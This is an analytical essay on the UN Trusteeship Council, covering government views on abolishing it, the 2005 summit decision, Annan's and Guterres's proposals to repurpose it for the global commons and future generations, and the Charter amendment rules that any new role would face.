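Antigua and Barbuda's objection was the most awkward for Malta, because the two countries shared the same aims. After reading the report by the UN General Assembly's legal committee on the Maltese item, Antigua and Barbuda said it was among the countries keenest to preserve the common heritage, as it had shown in debates on Antarctica. It still saw no reason to keep the Council, because the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, could already take up everything Malta had raised. It also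 thought that the UN, under severe financial constraint, should do fewer things more efficiently.

Antigua also anticipated the objection that the Council already existed and so would not count as a new body. It replied that other bodies were already responsible for the work, so giving it to the Council would still be expansion or needless duplication.

Antigua and Malaysia had brought Antarctica before the Assembly in 1983, hoping the world would manage it as common heritage instead of leaving it to a small group of treaty members. Both now wanted to abolish the Council, which Malta was proposing as trustee of the common heritage. Malaysia gave its reason in a single sentence and did not mention the commons, so it may have regarded the two questions as separate. Still, if Malta could not persuade these two, it was going to struggle with governments that cared less about the commons.

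Belarus thought a revived Council would duplicate the work of existing bodies, including the UN Environment Programme and the International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping. It expected the Council to need considerable sums from a UN budget already in serious difficulty. It also warned that many states associated the Council with the colonial past.

The last of these points has less support in the survey than one might expect. Belarus was reporting how other countries felt, and had held its own UN seat since 1945. Jamaica, Malaysia, Zimbabwe and Antigua had all been British colonies within living memory, but none gave colonial associations as a reason. Jamaica thought the Council had succeeded, and Colombia called its part in decolonisation one of the UN's greatest achievements. These governments wanted to close the Council because its work was complete, and were not embarrassed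 by its past.

Duplication and cost are good arguments against giving the Council new work. They give little reason to close it while it is inactive, because it duplicates no other body's work and spends almost nothing. A government could agree with everything Antigua and Belarus wrote about the commons and still see no need to amend the Charter.

Norway agreed that the Council had fulfilled its mandate but doubted that removing it by formal amendment was advisable. It suggested that the UN cut unnecessary meetings and reports instead. No other government in the survey took this view, but the UN has since done more or less what Norway suggested.

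New Zealand objected to Malta's plan on different grounds. It agreed that the UN's environmental machinery needed close examination, but thought Malta was considering only a small part of the subject. It wanted the Commission on Sustainable Development, created to follow up the 1992 Rio conference, to consider the matter first, ahead of a special session of the Assembly in June 1997. Annan published his own trusteeship proposal a few weeks after that session ended.

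### The American case for abolishing first

The United States made the fullest argument for abolition, and the only one to deal seriously with the option of doing nothing. It started from Boutros-Ghali's recommendation and agreed that the Council had finished its work. It called the Council sensible for giving up regular meetings, and noted that in practice the Council no longer met and had no budget.

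The Americans admitted that this made it tempting to let the Council exist in theory rather than make the effort to remove it from the Charter, but they thought governments should resist. They said keeping a defunct organ was contrary to the rational and practical reform the UN was supposed to be carrying out, and encouraged the inertia the Secretary-General had rejected.

The American position on proposals for a new role was mostly about procedure. The United States said governments should examine any such proposal on its merits, whether it meant remodelling the Council or creating a different organ. But it expected this to be complex, political and lengthy, and believed it would require major changes to the Charter, since many articles refer to the Council or to trusteeship. It saw deleting the Council, with its existing mandate and membership, as legal tidying that the Assembly could begin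 immediately. Governments should keep the two tasks separate, it said, and the working group already discussing how to strengthen the UN could consider any new organ.

A government that agrees the Council's work on trust territories is over should be able to support closing it without first settling the future of the oceans. If giving the Council a new role would require extensive amendment of the UN Charter anyway, keeping it in the meantime saves supporters of that role very little work.

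But closing the Council first would have made a trustee for the commons harder to create, because its supporters would have had to persuade governments to add a principal organ to the Charter rather than find work for an existing one. Annan could not have argued, as he did the following year, that member states had evidently decided to keep the Council and might as well use it. A government that opposed any such trustee would also have wanted to close the Council first, although the Americans raised no objection to the idea itself.

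The United States also wanted the Assembly to proceed as it had with the "enemy state" clauses, which allowed special measures against the losing side in the Second World War. The Assembly had called for their removal on 11 December 1995, the same day it asked for views on the Council. New Zealand proposed the same method, with one amendment at the end to remove everything obsolete. Almost 31 years after the Assembly's call, the enemy state clauses are still in the Charter. Governments readily agree that a provision is obsolete, but so far they have not treated that as enough reason to amend the Charter.

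### The decision of 2005

The survey did not lead to a decision. The Special Committee on the Charter, which considers how to strengthen the UN, had the Council's future on its agenda while replies were still coming in (United Nations, 1996). Its report two years later still included a section on the subject (United Nations, 1998).

Momentum for closing the Trusteeship Council came from the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which Annan appointed in 2003 after the invasion of Iraq had split the Security Council. Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand, chaired the sixteen-member panel. Its report, published by the United Nations in December 2004, recommended some "modest changes" to the Charter, including deleting Chapter XIII, which covers the Trusteeship Council.

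The panel praised the Council for its part in decolonisation, then argued that the UN should reject any revival of the "mentalities and forms of colonialism". No government had given this reason for closing the Council in 1996, at least not in that form. Belarus had worried about the Council's past, whereas the panel worried about how someone might use it in future.

Deleting Chapter XIII would not have removed that danger, because Chapter XII, on the trusteeship system, would have stayed in the Charter. The General Assembly and the Security Council could still have approved new trusteeship agreements, with one fewer body to supervise them.

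The panel included a former minister, ambassador or general from each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, among them Yevgeny Primakov of Russia, Qian Qichen of China and Brent Scowcroft of the United States. They sat as individuals and could not commit their governments, but their agreement suggests that none of those governments strongly opposed abolition. Annan had limited the panel's work to peace and security, broadly interpreted, which may be why its paragraph on the Council did not mention the global commons.

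Annan took up the recommendation in his March 2005 reform report, *In Larger Freedom*. He wrote that the Council's work was "long since complete" and that governments should delete Chapter XIII, which reversed his 1997 proposal. He credited his 1997 report with better coordination among UN agencies but did not mention its trusteeship idea in that passage, and he did not explain the reversal when he called for the deletion.

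Annan's other recommendations offer some clues. He observed that the founders had given the UN three Councils (Security, Economic and Social, and Trusteeship), but that the division of responsibilities among them had become less and less balanced, with the Trusteeship Council reduced to "a purely formal existence". He wanted to restore the balance by making a human rights council the third. Malta had started from a similar premise about balance among the principal organs, but had concluded that the UN must keep the Trusteeship Council.

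He was still interested in the environment. He counted more than 400 environmental treaties and complained, much as he had in 1998, that the system for managing them was fragmented. But he now wanted a more integrated structure built on existing institutions, such as the UN Environment Programme and the treaty bodies. Antigua had recommended something similar nine years earlier.

He also wrote that he had largely limited himself to decisions that were "both needed and achievable in 2005", which is probably the most important clue to why he dropped the idea. Governments had not created a trustee for the commons in the nearly eight years since he first suggested one. In the later report, he does not argue that the idea had been wrong.

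World leaders meeting in New York that September agreed on the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005). They stated in paragraph 176 that the Council "no longer meets and has no remaining functions", and that they should therefore delete Chapter XIII and the references to the Council in Chapter XII. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote. This is far better evidence of what governments thought than 19 letters, since every member state had the chance to object and even Malta did not. But the paragraph was one of 178, and few governments would have held up the whole package for the sake of the Trusteeship Council.

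The leaders chose weaker wording for the Council than for the enemy state clauses. They wrote that they "should delete" the chapter on the Council, but in the next paragraph that they "resolve to delete" the clauses. The panel and Annan had also wanted to remove the Military Staff Committee, but the leaders only asked the Security Council to consider its future. The stronger wording made no difference, because nobody has carried out either deletion.

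The Summit's paragraph on the Council was also loosely drafted. It said the Council no longer meets, but the Council still meets to elect its officers. It mentioned only Chapters XII and XIII, although the United States had pointed out in 1996 that the Council also appears elsewhere in the Charter, including in Article 7, which lists the principal organs. An amendment that followed the Summit's wording literally would have left the Council on that list, with no rules on its members or powers. Closing the Council would have required a more carefully drafted amendment, and no government has brought one to a vote.

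At the same summit, leaders resolved to create a Human Rights Council, and the General Assembly did so by resolution six months later. This required no Charter amendment because the new council was a subsidiary of the Assembly. Closing the Trusteeship Council does require one. The panel had suggested deleting Chapter XIII alongside an enlargement of the Security Council, which would have required amending the Charter anyway, but governments could not agree on the enlargement. To make the deletion on its own, some 130 states would have to complete their ratification procedures for an amendment that changed nothing in practice. Chapter XIII therefore remains in force, unchanged since 1945, and the Trusteeship Council is still a principal organ even though almost every government has agreed that it is not needed.

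### Keeping it for territories

Others have wanted to keep the Council available to supervise territories again. Somalia, a former trust territory, lost its government in 1991, and the following year two American writers, Gerald Helman and Steven Ratner, proposed that the UN act as conservator for failed states. But Article 78 of the UN Charter excludes from trusteeship any territory that has become a UN member, such as Somalia, and governments cited it when they discussed the Council's future.

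Malta nonetheless argued in 1996 that the UN should not dismantle machinery it might need in an unforeseen crisis. States could still voluntarily place territories under trusteeship through Article 77. Sweden thought this unlikely, and believed that principal organs with a wider membership could do the work if the need arose. Sweden's main point held up in 1999, when the Security Council set up UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor without using the Trusteeship Council.

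The war in Gaza revived the case for keeping the Council for territories. In IPS's *Can the UN Trusteeship Council be an Important Part of the Solution* (2025), Ingeborg Breines, a former president of the International Peace Bureau, proposed a UN protectorate over Gaza, the West Bank, Jerusalem and Israel for about ten years. The UN's 1947 partition plan, which would have had the Council oversee Jerusalem, was a partial precedent. Breines expected Israel to protest, and wanted the General Assembly to decide so as to avoid an American veto.

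Article 78 of the UN Charter rules out trusteeship for Israel because it is a UN member. Gaza and the West Bank are not members, but a trusteeship there would need an agreement among the states directly concerned, which the General Assembly cannot impose. In November 2025 the Security Council instead endorsed a Board of Peace, chaired by US President Donald Trump, as a transitional administration for Gaza, and asked it for a written report every six months. The Trusteeship Council met 25 days later and elected its officers.

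## The case for a forum on future generations and global risks

Secretary-General António Guterres brought the Trusteeship Council back into the UN's plans in September 2021, sixteen years after world leaders had agreed to delete it from the Charter. He did so in *Our Common Agenda*, a report that governments had requested in their 2020 declaration on the UN's 75th anniversary. Only paragraph 125 of the sixty-page report discusses the Council.

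Guterres recalled there that earlier Secretaries-General, commissions and some governments had wanted to use the Council for the global commons. He invited states to build on this by making the Council a "multi-stakeholder body" and, above all, a forum to deliberate on behalf of "succeeding generations". It could also advise on the long-term governance of the global commons, on global public goods and on global public risks. Global public goods, such as the control of infectious disease, benefit people everywhere, and no country can secure them alone. Global public risks, such as pandemics, are dangers of similar reach.

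He put the invitation in the part of the report meant for member states, and opened the paragraph by conceding that decisions about the principal organs were theirs. The part on what the UN's own staff would do included two related ideas, a Special Envoy for Future Generations and a Futures Lab to improve the UN's forecasting. That July, in IPS's *Is it Time to Create a UN Political Body for Climate Change?* (2021), Adam Day of the UN University had already said he thought an envoy more likely than a new role for the Council, because a Secretary-General could create the post without the General Assembly.

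In their 2020 declaration, governments called for reform of three principal UN organs: the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. They had not asked for any change to the Trusteeship Council, which Guterres added himself.

### What changed from the 1997 version

Annan's forum would have looked after the environment and certain shared areas, but he did not say exactly for whom. In 2021, Guterres named people not yet born as the beneficiaries and made duties to them the main purpose of his proposal. The Commission on Global Governance had included such duties in its 1995 plan, but as one item in a scheme about oceans, air and space.

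The subject matter also grew, from particular places (the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space) to public goods and public risks, which can include almost any lasting problem. Before the report came out, Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN Population Division, was already telling IPS that a Council redesigned for climate change must also deal with population growth. A body with such a wide remit would have trouble deciding what to leave to others. Antigua and Belarus had made the same objection to a much narrower plan in 1996.

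Membership changed the most between Annan's proposal and Guterres's, and it was also the least clear part. Annan wanted governments to meet as trustees, with some link to civil society. Guterres proposed a "multi-stakeholder" body, the UN's term for one in which companies, charities, scientists or cities take part alongside governments. He did not say which of these groups would sit on the Council, who would choose them or whether they would vote. SDG Action, which welcomed the idea, summarised it as an "inter-governmental body" but then quoted the sentence in which Guterres called it "multi-stakeholder".

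### Speaking for people who do not yet exist

Supporters argue that future generations lack representation, because governments answer to people who are alive now and can pass the burdens of their decisions on to people not yet born. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, lists climate change, the loss of species, depleted resources and public debt as examples, and blames the design of institutions as well as short political cycles. According to projections in Guterres's United Nations policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), more than 10 billion people will be born before 2100, most of them in countries that are now poor or middle-income.

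States already accept in principle that future generations matter. The brief counts nearly 400 General Assembly resolutions that mention them, and cites an estimate that almost half of all written constitutions do too. It also notes that the UN has no dedicated mechanism for acting on this concern. This gap is probably the supporters' best evidence, because it suggests that another declaration would not change much on its own.

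Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, gave the idea its best-known philosophical form in the 1980s, in her article *The Planetary Trust* and then her book *In Fairness to Future Generations*. She argued that each generation receives the planet's natural and cultural heritage both as a beneficiary, entitled to use it, and as a trustee, obliged to pass it on in no worse condition. From this she derived three duties: to conserve the range of options open to later people, to maintain the planet's quality, and to give everyone fair access to the inheritance.

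Brown Weiss's scheme faces a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A large change in energy policy, for example, alters where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations the people born will be different from those who would otherwise have existed. Somebody born into a depleted world in 2200 cannot easily complain that a better policy would have left them better off, because under that policy they would never have been born. She replied that the rights belong to each generation as a group, whoever turns out to be in it. Ordinary trusts work in much the same way, since a person can leave money to unborn grandchildren without knowing who they will be.

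A trustee must also know what the beneficiaries want. Guterres's brief says there is a great deal about future people that nobody can presume to know, so it aims instead to preserve their ability to decide for themselves. The Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith organisation, built the same idea into a proposed amendment to the UN Charter. Under the amendment, set out in its *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council*, the Council would "act as trustee for and in the best interests of future generations", especially in managing the global commons. It would aim to preserve their right of self-determination and to prevent actions that would foreclose it.

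This neatly adapts the old system, in which the Council supervised territories until their people could choose their own future. It also gives the trustee a fairly definite test, since some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are plainly irreversible and others are not. But the proposed wording is narrower than Guterres's because it covers public goods and risks only where they are associated with managing the commons. A laboratory accident that started a pandemic might fall outside it.

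The Parliament also wanted the Council to be an "Advocate for Future Generations" in decisions under UN treaties. This role differs from a trustee's because an advocate argues one side and leaves the decision to somebody else, whereas a trustee has to decide, or at least manage something. The amendment deals only with the Council's purpose. If governments adopted it as written and left Article 86 alone, the five permanent members of the Security Council would be the trustees for future generations.

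Guterres's brief goes too far when it says there is "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and taking account of future ones. Many policies do both, including the brief's examples of repairing the ozone layer and preparing for pandemics. But if the two never conflicted, a government that looked after its present citizens properly would also look after their descendants, who would not need separate representation. The case for a trustee is strongest when present people would have to give something up, which is also when governments have the least reason to create one.

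Supporters can also argue that a standing organ is more durable than a single official's post. An envoy depends on the Secretary-General who makes the appointment, and the next one can let the post lapse, whereas the Trusteeship Council has survived a summit's decision to abolish it. SDG Action, which wanted the Council to act as a "trustee of the future", conceded that preventive action is harder to agree on than corrective action because the damage has not happened yet. It hoped that good scientific projections would persuade governments to act, though climate negotiators have had such projections for decades and still have trouble agreeing.

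### What 189 futurists thought

Guterres's office asked the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington with a worldwide network of futurists, to survey forecasting specialists on five proposals in *Our Common Agenda*: the Council, the Futures Lab, the envoy, a world summit on the future, and regular UN reports on global risks. The Project published the results in *Five UN Foresight Elements of Our Common Agenda* (2022). The 189 respondents, from 54 countries, answered between 9 May and 1 July 2022. About half of the respondents had twenty or more years of experience.

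The method was a Real-Time Delphi. Participants in a Delphi study see one another's anonymous answers and can then revise their own, and the real-time version lets them do so as often as they like until the survey closes. A panellist who described the process in Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* (2023) valued how it made people consider new perspectives. The method is good for collecting and improving ideas but poor for counting independent opinions, since participants influence each other by design.

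For each proposal, panellists rated how critical it was to improving "global foresight", said what would make it succeed, and could add comments. Over half the panel rated the Futures Lab the most critical of the five, and nearly 40 per cent saw the risk reports as very critical. The written summary gives no such figure for the Council. It takes a phrase almost word for word from a single comment, calling the change to the Council "the most important UN structural reform for foresight", and makes it sound like the panel's verdict. The panellist who wrote that comment had to guess who would be on the Council, adding that "Multi-stakeholder I assume means" business, academia and charities as well as states.

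The panellists' comments are more useful than their ratings. Several liked the idea because no existing body is accountable for future issues, so governments can pass responsibility to one another. Others expected a mixed membership to be more objective than one based on regional politics. Panellists repeatedly cited the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future as a model, partly because its members can talk away from publicity. One panellist noted that similar bodies in Wales, Finland and Hungary had achieved as much as their resources allowed.

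The panellists disagreed about nearly everything else. Some wanted the Council to take binding decisions and enforce the results of the summit, while another wanted it to offer insights, not "compel behavior". One proposed a democratically chosen membership, and another thought at least half the members should be "highly experienced polymaths". The sceptics suggested improving existing UN agencies, hiring expert advisers, or creating a voluntary compact instead of the Council. One panellist warned that the Council and the Futures Lab might end up competing.

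The study cannot support the report's opening claim that the international foresight community "overwhelmingly endorses" all five proposals. Its organisers chose the panel through their own local branches and two associations of futurists, according to The Millennium Project's press release *The United Nations Takes on the Future* (2022). The list of participants includes Jerome Glenn, who runs the project, and 21 people from Chile but only seven from all of Africa. The Millennium Project ended its announcement of the results by asking readers to lobby their foreign ministers if they agreed.

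Participation was also limited. Of the panel's 1,463 answers, 983 were comments. If the other 480 were ratings, each of the five proposals received only about 96 on average, from roughly half the panel. Mindplex confirms that some people who began the questionnaire did not finish it.

A larger problem is that the study's questions concerned a different body from the one Guterres had described. He wanted a forum to act for succeeding generations. The questionnaire described it as a "Multi-stakeholder Foresight Body", and respondents were asked whether it would improve forecasting. As professional forecasters, they were likely to say yes. The questions did not cover whether the Council could legitimately represent future generations or whether governments would allow it to.

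### How the Council dropped out

By March 2023 Guterres was preparing for the 2024 Summit of the Future and had begun turning his proposals into recommendations. His brief on future generations came out on 9 March, the first of eleven planned before the end of July (Aydoğan, Bonaccorsi and Schmidt, 2023). It opens by suggesting an envoy, better use of foresight and data, a declaration on duties to future generations, and a "dedicated intergovernmental forum", but this list does not include the Trusteeship Council.

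The forum took over a reduced version of the Council's proposed role. It would help governments carry out the declaration and compare their experience, but its description as "intergovernmental" left out the companies and charities. Under the brief, the envoy could also report to such a forum if governments "established or identified" one. "Identified" could include an existing body, possibly even the Council, but Guterres had stopped naming the Council among his main proposals before governments had a draft of the summit's agreement to negotiate.

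According to the brief, governments asked during the consultations how to define future generations, how to balance duties to them against duties to people alive now, and how the proposals would serve existing goals on development, gender and human rights. These are polite objections to the whole idea, and none concerns the Council in particular. The second question matters most to poorer countries, which could reasonably fear that spending on behalf of people in 2100 would compete for money with schools and clinics today. Guterres answered that the first duty to future generations is to keep the promises already made to people alive today.

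Guterres had also appointed a High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. According to the United Nations University's announcement, its remit included the interests of future generations, major risks and the global commons, so it could take up paragraph 125, though its advice was not binding. In its 2023 report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, the board called the unborn the "most excluded group" in the multilateral system and said people could meet their responsibilities to them only by acting "in trusteeship for the planet". However, the proposals listed in the report's summary do not mention the Trusteeship Council.

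The Board divided the work among other bodies. It wanted the envoy to have a broad mandate to hold the UN system to its commitments to future generations. It proposed a new threats council, with independent monitoring, for pandemics. A stronger UN Environment Programme would handle the environment, with rapporteurs to investigate violations and report on them publicly, much as the Trusteeship Council once sent missions to the territories. Every major environmental convention would have to report to the General Assembly each year. The Board's plan therefore included the duty to report that Malta's had lacked, but the reports would not go to the Trusteeship Council.

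Some supporters still backed repurposing the Trusteeship Council. The UN invited contributions to the first draft of the Pact for the Future, the summit's main agreement, and the World Future Council, a German foundation, sent a text that mentioned the repurposing as though the UN had already adopted the idea. Others had turned to the proposed replacements. In May 2024 a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2024) made the case for an envoy and a UN forum on future generations.

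World leaders adopted the Pact in September 2024 and annexed a Declaration on Future Generations to it. They neither gave the Council a new role, as Guterres had invited them to do, nor created the forum he had asked for in its place. The follow-up is much lighter. Our Future Agenda's guide to the text, *Declaration on Future Generations*, lists a report by the Secretary-General on how governments are carrying out the declaration and a high-level General Assembly meeting in 2028 to review progress. The leaders also recognised the proposal for an envoy, three years after Guterres first made it. Pierre Cannet of the environmental law charity ClientEarth said in Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* that the declaration and the envoy would help ensure that national self-interest did not alone determine the common future.

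Guterres described the envoy's post as having "advisory and advocacy functions" and no operational ones. The envoy could warn governments about the long-term effects of a policy, but could not require them to reply. Day had nonetheless correctly forecast in July 2021 that the idea of an envoy would get further than that of a new body. Governments could welcome an envoy without giving up any authority or agreeing on who should sit on such a body.

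In March 2025, under severe financial pressure, Guterres began UN80, a further reform to find savings, review the tasks governments have given the UN, and consider merging or rearranging its agencies. This does not help the case for a new forum, which would need staff, meetings and a budget. It also adds little to the case for abolishing the Council, since closing it would save almost nothing. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to report on the declaration in time for the 2028 review.

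## Whether a new purpose requires amending the UN Charter

Annan in 1997 and Guterres in 2021 proposed new work for the Trusteeship Council, but neither explained whether it could take on that work under the current Charter. If the Charter has to be amended, any permanent member of the Security Council can block the plan by not ratifying the amendment.

### What an amendment takes

Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, two thirds of the members of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment. Two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. The UN has 193 members, so an amendment needs 129 votes and then 129 ratifications.

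Article 108 requires two thirds of all UN members to vote for an amendment, so 65 absent governments could defeat one without anybody voting against it. On other important questions, the General Assembly needs only two thirds of the members present and voting, so absences and abstentions lower the number of votes required.

The Security Council's five permanent members have no veto when the General Assembly votes on a Charter amendment, but the amendment takes effect only if all five ratify it. This gives each of them a stronger veto than it has in the Security Council, where a resolution can pass if a permanent member abstains. A permanent member that does not ratify the amendment blocks it for every country, and the Charter sets no deadline for ratification. In the United States, the president would need the consent of two thirds of the senators present before ratifying.

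Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter. Calling one takes the votes of two thirds of the Assembly's members and any nine of the Security Council's fifteen, so no permanent member can veto it. But any changes the conference recommends need the same 129 ratifications, again including the permanent five. According to *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026), the Assembly decided in November 1955 to hold such a conference "at an appropriate time", and the Security Council concurred a month later despite a Soviet vote against. Governments have still not held the conference.

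A review conference has some support again. Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for one in November 2024. Heba Aly, who directs a coalition campaigning for a conference, argues in CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that it is "very much within reach". She may be right that one can be called, but ratifying any amendment it proposed would be no easier than it is now.

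### The amendments so far

The Assembly has adopted amendments in three years, and all of them came into force.

| Adopted | In force | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 | 20 months | The Security Council grew from 11 to 15 members, and the votes it needs for a decision rose from seven to nine; the Economic and Social Council grew from 18 to 27 members |
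| 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 | Nearly 30 months | The Security Council votes needed to call a review conference rose from seven to nine |
| 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 | 21 months | The Economic and Social Council grew from 27 to 54 members |

Supporters of a new role for the Trusteeship Council can take some encouragement from the 1963 vote to enlarge the Security Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against the amendment, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members ratified it within two years. Ryan thinks the weight of a UN membership transformed by decolonisation changed their calculations, though he points out that the enlargement did not affect their veto.

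The 1965 amendment took longer than either of the others, even though it only corrected a number in Article 109 that the enlargement had made out of date and nobody had much reason to oppose it. Governments are evidently slow to ratify a change that makes little practical difference, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delete the Trusteeship Council just to tidy the Charter.

These amendments changed only the numbers of seats or votes, whereas repurposing the Trusteeship Council would give a principal organ a new area of responsibility. The last amendment took effect 53 years ago, when the UN had 135 members.

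### The "enemy state" clauses

The closest comparison is with the clauses in Articles 53, 77 and 107 on "enemy states", the losing side in the Second World War.

*Changing The Charter* (Willson, 1996) traces the attempt to remove these clauses. Romania, Colombia and the Philippines suggested it in the 1970s, and Poland's foreign minister formally proposed it in 1994. That year the Assembly noted that the clauses were no longer valid, by 155 votes to none, with only North Korea abstaining. In March 1995 the UN's Special Committee on the Charter recommended deleting them, the first amendment it had proposed since its creation in 1974. The Assembly called for deletion that December, and world leaders repeated the call in 2005, but no one put an amendment to a vote.

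It is probably too late now to delete the Charter's "enemy state clauses". Japan asked the General Assembly to do so on 22 September 2026. Six days later China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, replied that the clauses should not be altered or deleted and called them "extremely relevant today", citing what he described as Japan's remilitarisation, according to Xinhua's *UN Charter "enemy state clauses" should stay* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, has also reaffirmed their legal validity, as Huang (2026) notes with approval in *Reaffirming the "Enemy State Clauses" is essential*. Global Times' *'Enemy state clauses' a mirror reflecting Tokyo's dangerous scheme* (2026) is correct on the legal point that the clauses stand until governments meet the conditions of Article 108, whatever one thinks of its view of Japan.

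In 1994 no government voted to keep the Charter's enemy state clauses, but today at least one permanent member, China, would refuse to ratify their removal. Governments had assumed that they could wait for a convenient moment to remove the clauses, and they assumed the same about the Trusteeship Council. Under New Zealand's plan to delete everything obsolete in one amendment, China's refusal would now block the Council's removal as well. No permanent member has a comparable reason to defend the Council, but none has much reason to remove it soon.

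### Whether the Council could do without an amendment

Malta came closest to making a legal argument that the Charter did not need amending. In the replies the United Nations published in 1996, it relied on Article 77(1)(c), which admits territories "voluntarily placed under the system by states responsible for their administration". Malta said the Council still had its powers under this clause, and it regarded the seabed and similar areas as new territories in trust.

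The clause fits the global commons badly. No state is responsible for administering the high seas or the Moon, so no state can hand them over. Article 79 also requires "the states directly concerned" to agree the terms, which for the atmosphere would mean every state. The national claims in Antarctica are a partial exception, but most other governments do not recognise them.

Article 77(1)(c) might work for something much smaller. Norway, for example, could offer Bouvet Island, an uninhabited dependency in the South Atlantic, to be held in trust as a nature reserve. Even there, the Charter's aims for a trust territory would make little sense, since they include educating its inhabitants and helping them progress towards self-government.

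Article 78 keeps UN members out of the trusteeship system. It was written with Syria and Lebanon in mind, which France had held as mandates and which became founding members of the UN. The article does not affect the open ocean, but it is a serious obstacle to using the trusteeship system for what Malta called common concerns and Guterres called global public risks, because the forests, power stations and laboratories involved are mostly inside member states.

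The SDG Action essay relies on the word "areas" in Article 85. Apart from the difficulty with Article 82, this overlooks the rest of the sentence, which concerns trusteeship agreements. Article 75 provides for those agreements only for territories. Article 83 also refers to "the people of each strategic area", so the drafters were picturing places where people live. The essay accepts that Article 85, read in context, refers to the physical territories of 1945.

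Desai wants the Council to restart by amending its own rules. Article 90 lets it adopt rules of procedure, but the Charter covers the Council's procedure and its functions under separate headings, so the power to set procedure does not allow the Council to give itself new functions. The 1994 rule that lets the General Assembly or the Security Council call a meeting also requires them to act under "the relevant provisions of the Charter", in the wording Malta's ambassador gave the General Assembly in 1995.

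Those provisions are narrow. Article 87 covers the reports, petitions and visits of the old trusteeship system. It also allows "other actions", but only in conformity with trusteeship agreements, none of which remain in force. Article 88 requires the Council to write a questionnaire about the advancement of each trust territory's inhabitants, and the administering authority must base its annual report on it. An oceans trustee would need a similar power to demand reports, but the Charter gives the Council that power only over administering authorities.

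The best evidence against Malta's reading is that Article 66 requires the Economic and Social Council to perform any other functions the Assembly assigns to it, while the chapter on the Trusteeship Council has no such clause. The drafters knew how to write an open-ended mandate, and they gave one to the organ that already deals with economic and social questions.

Even if Malta were right about territories, the Trusteeship Council's membership would not change. Article 86 reserves the administrators' seats for UN member states, and the treaty bodies that Malta wanted as administrators are not states. The Security Council's five permanent members would therefore be the only trustees of the world's oceans.

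Malta could have relied more on the fact that the UN often changes without amending its Charter. Article 23 still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members, although Beijing took over the Chinese seat in 1971 after an Assembly vote, and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991 after a letter from Boris Yeltsin. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Security Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Willson also cites observer status, which the Charter does not mention but the Assembly has given to many organisations.

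These precedents show that governments can stretch the Charter's text a long way if they agree to. On the Trusteeship Council they have agreed on something like the opposite, since world leaders stated in 2005 that it had no remaining functions. Giving the Council power over the sea, which it has never had, would also stretch the text further than accepting abstentions in votes that the Security Council already had the power to hold.

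In 1996, several of Malta's allies conceded that giving the Council a new purpose would require amending the Charter. Lesotho admitted that a new mandate might raise constitutional problems, and wanted governments to deal with them in a general amendment of the Charter. Sweden said that the Council's functions, powers and membership would all have to change. Belarus and the United States, which opposed Malta's proposal, also expected extensive amendment. The Parliament of the World's Religions evidently agreed, since it framed its support for Guterres's idea as support for an amendment.

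The stricter reading is more convincing because, under the present Charter, the Council cannot demand reports on the global commons or admit the states that most depend on them. The Assembly could test this reading by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which Article 96 allows on any legal question, but it has not done so.

The necessary amendment could be fairly short, though. Governments would have to rewrite Article 86 on membership, and could add a sentence to Article 87 like the one that lets the Assembly assign new work to the Economic and Social Council. Many of the other articles that mention the Trusteeship Council, such as those on the Secretary-General and UN staff, only name it and could stay as they are. The difficulty is getting the required votes and ratifications, which are the same however short the amendment is.

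### What each route could deliver

Only a full amendment could make the Council a trustee with real authority. It would bind all 193 members, including any that had voted against it. Under Article 103, Charter obligations also prevail over those in other treaties. Governments could therefore add the duty to report that Malta's plan lacked, and that duty would apply even to the United States, which has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. They could also give seats to island states or reserve some for particular regions.

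A review conference could propose such an amendment as part of a larger bargain. Ryan argues that it could also agree on interpretations of existing provisions, which would need no ratification. The conference might, for instance, endorse a looser reading of Article 87. That reading would give the Council some political justification for discussing the oceans, but it could not add members to the Council. The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2026) proposes the most extensive amendment possible, a replacement for the whole Charter.

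The Assembly could instead use the Council informally, as it is, by calling a meeting under the 1994 rules and asking for advice on a subject such as orbital debris. This would still stretch the Council's functions, but a non-binding discussion is unlikely to provoke a lawsuit. The Council's five members could send scientists as their representatives. Three votes would be enough to adopt an opinion or to refuse to discuss the subject.

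These five governments include the countries that launch the most into space, so their opinion on orbital debris could be useful, but it would be much harder to present it as the view of humanity. The Marshall Islands' request about nuclear testing is better suited to the Council in its present form, because it concerns what the Council did under its original mandate.

The remaining option is for the Assembly to create a new body under Article 22, which lets it set up whatever subsidiary organs it considers necessary for its work. An ordinary resolution needs a simple majority of the members present and voting, and budgetary questions need two thirds. Permanent members of the Security Council have no veto in the Assembly. In March 2006 the Assembly created the Human Rights Council by 170 votes to four, with the United States voting against.

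The UN General Assembly can choose any membership it likes for a subsidiary body. Just before Malta introduced its item in November 1995, the Assembly filled half the seats on the Governing Council of the UN Environment Programme. The states it elected included the Marshall Islands and Samoa, both former trust territories. As members, they could help supervise the UN's environmental work, but neither could have won a seat on the Trusteeship Council.

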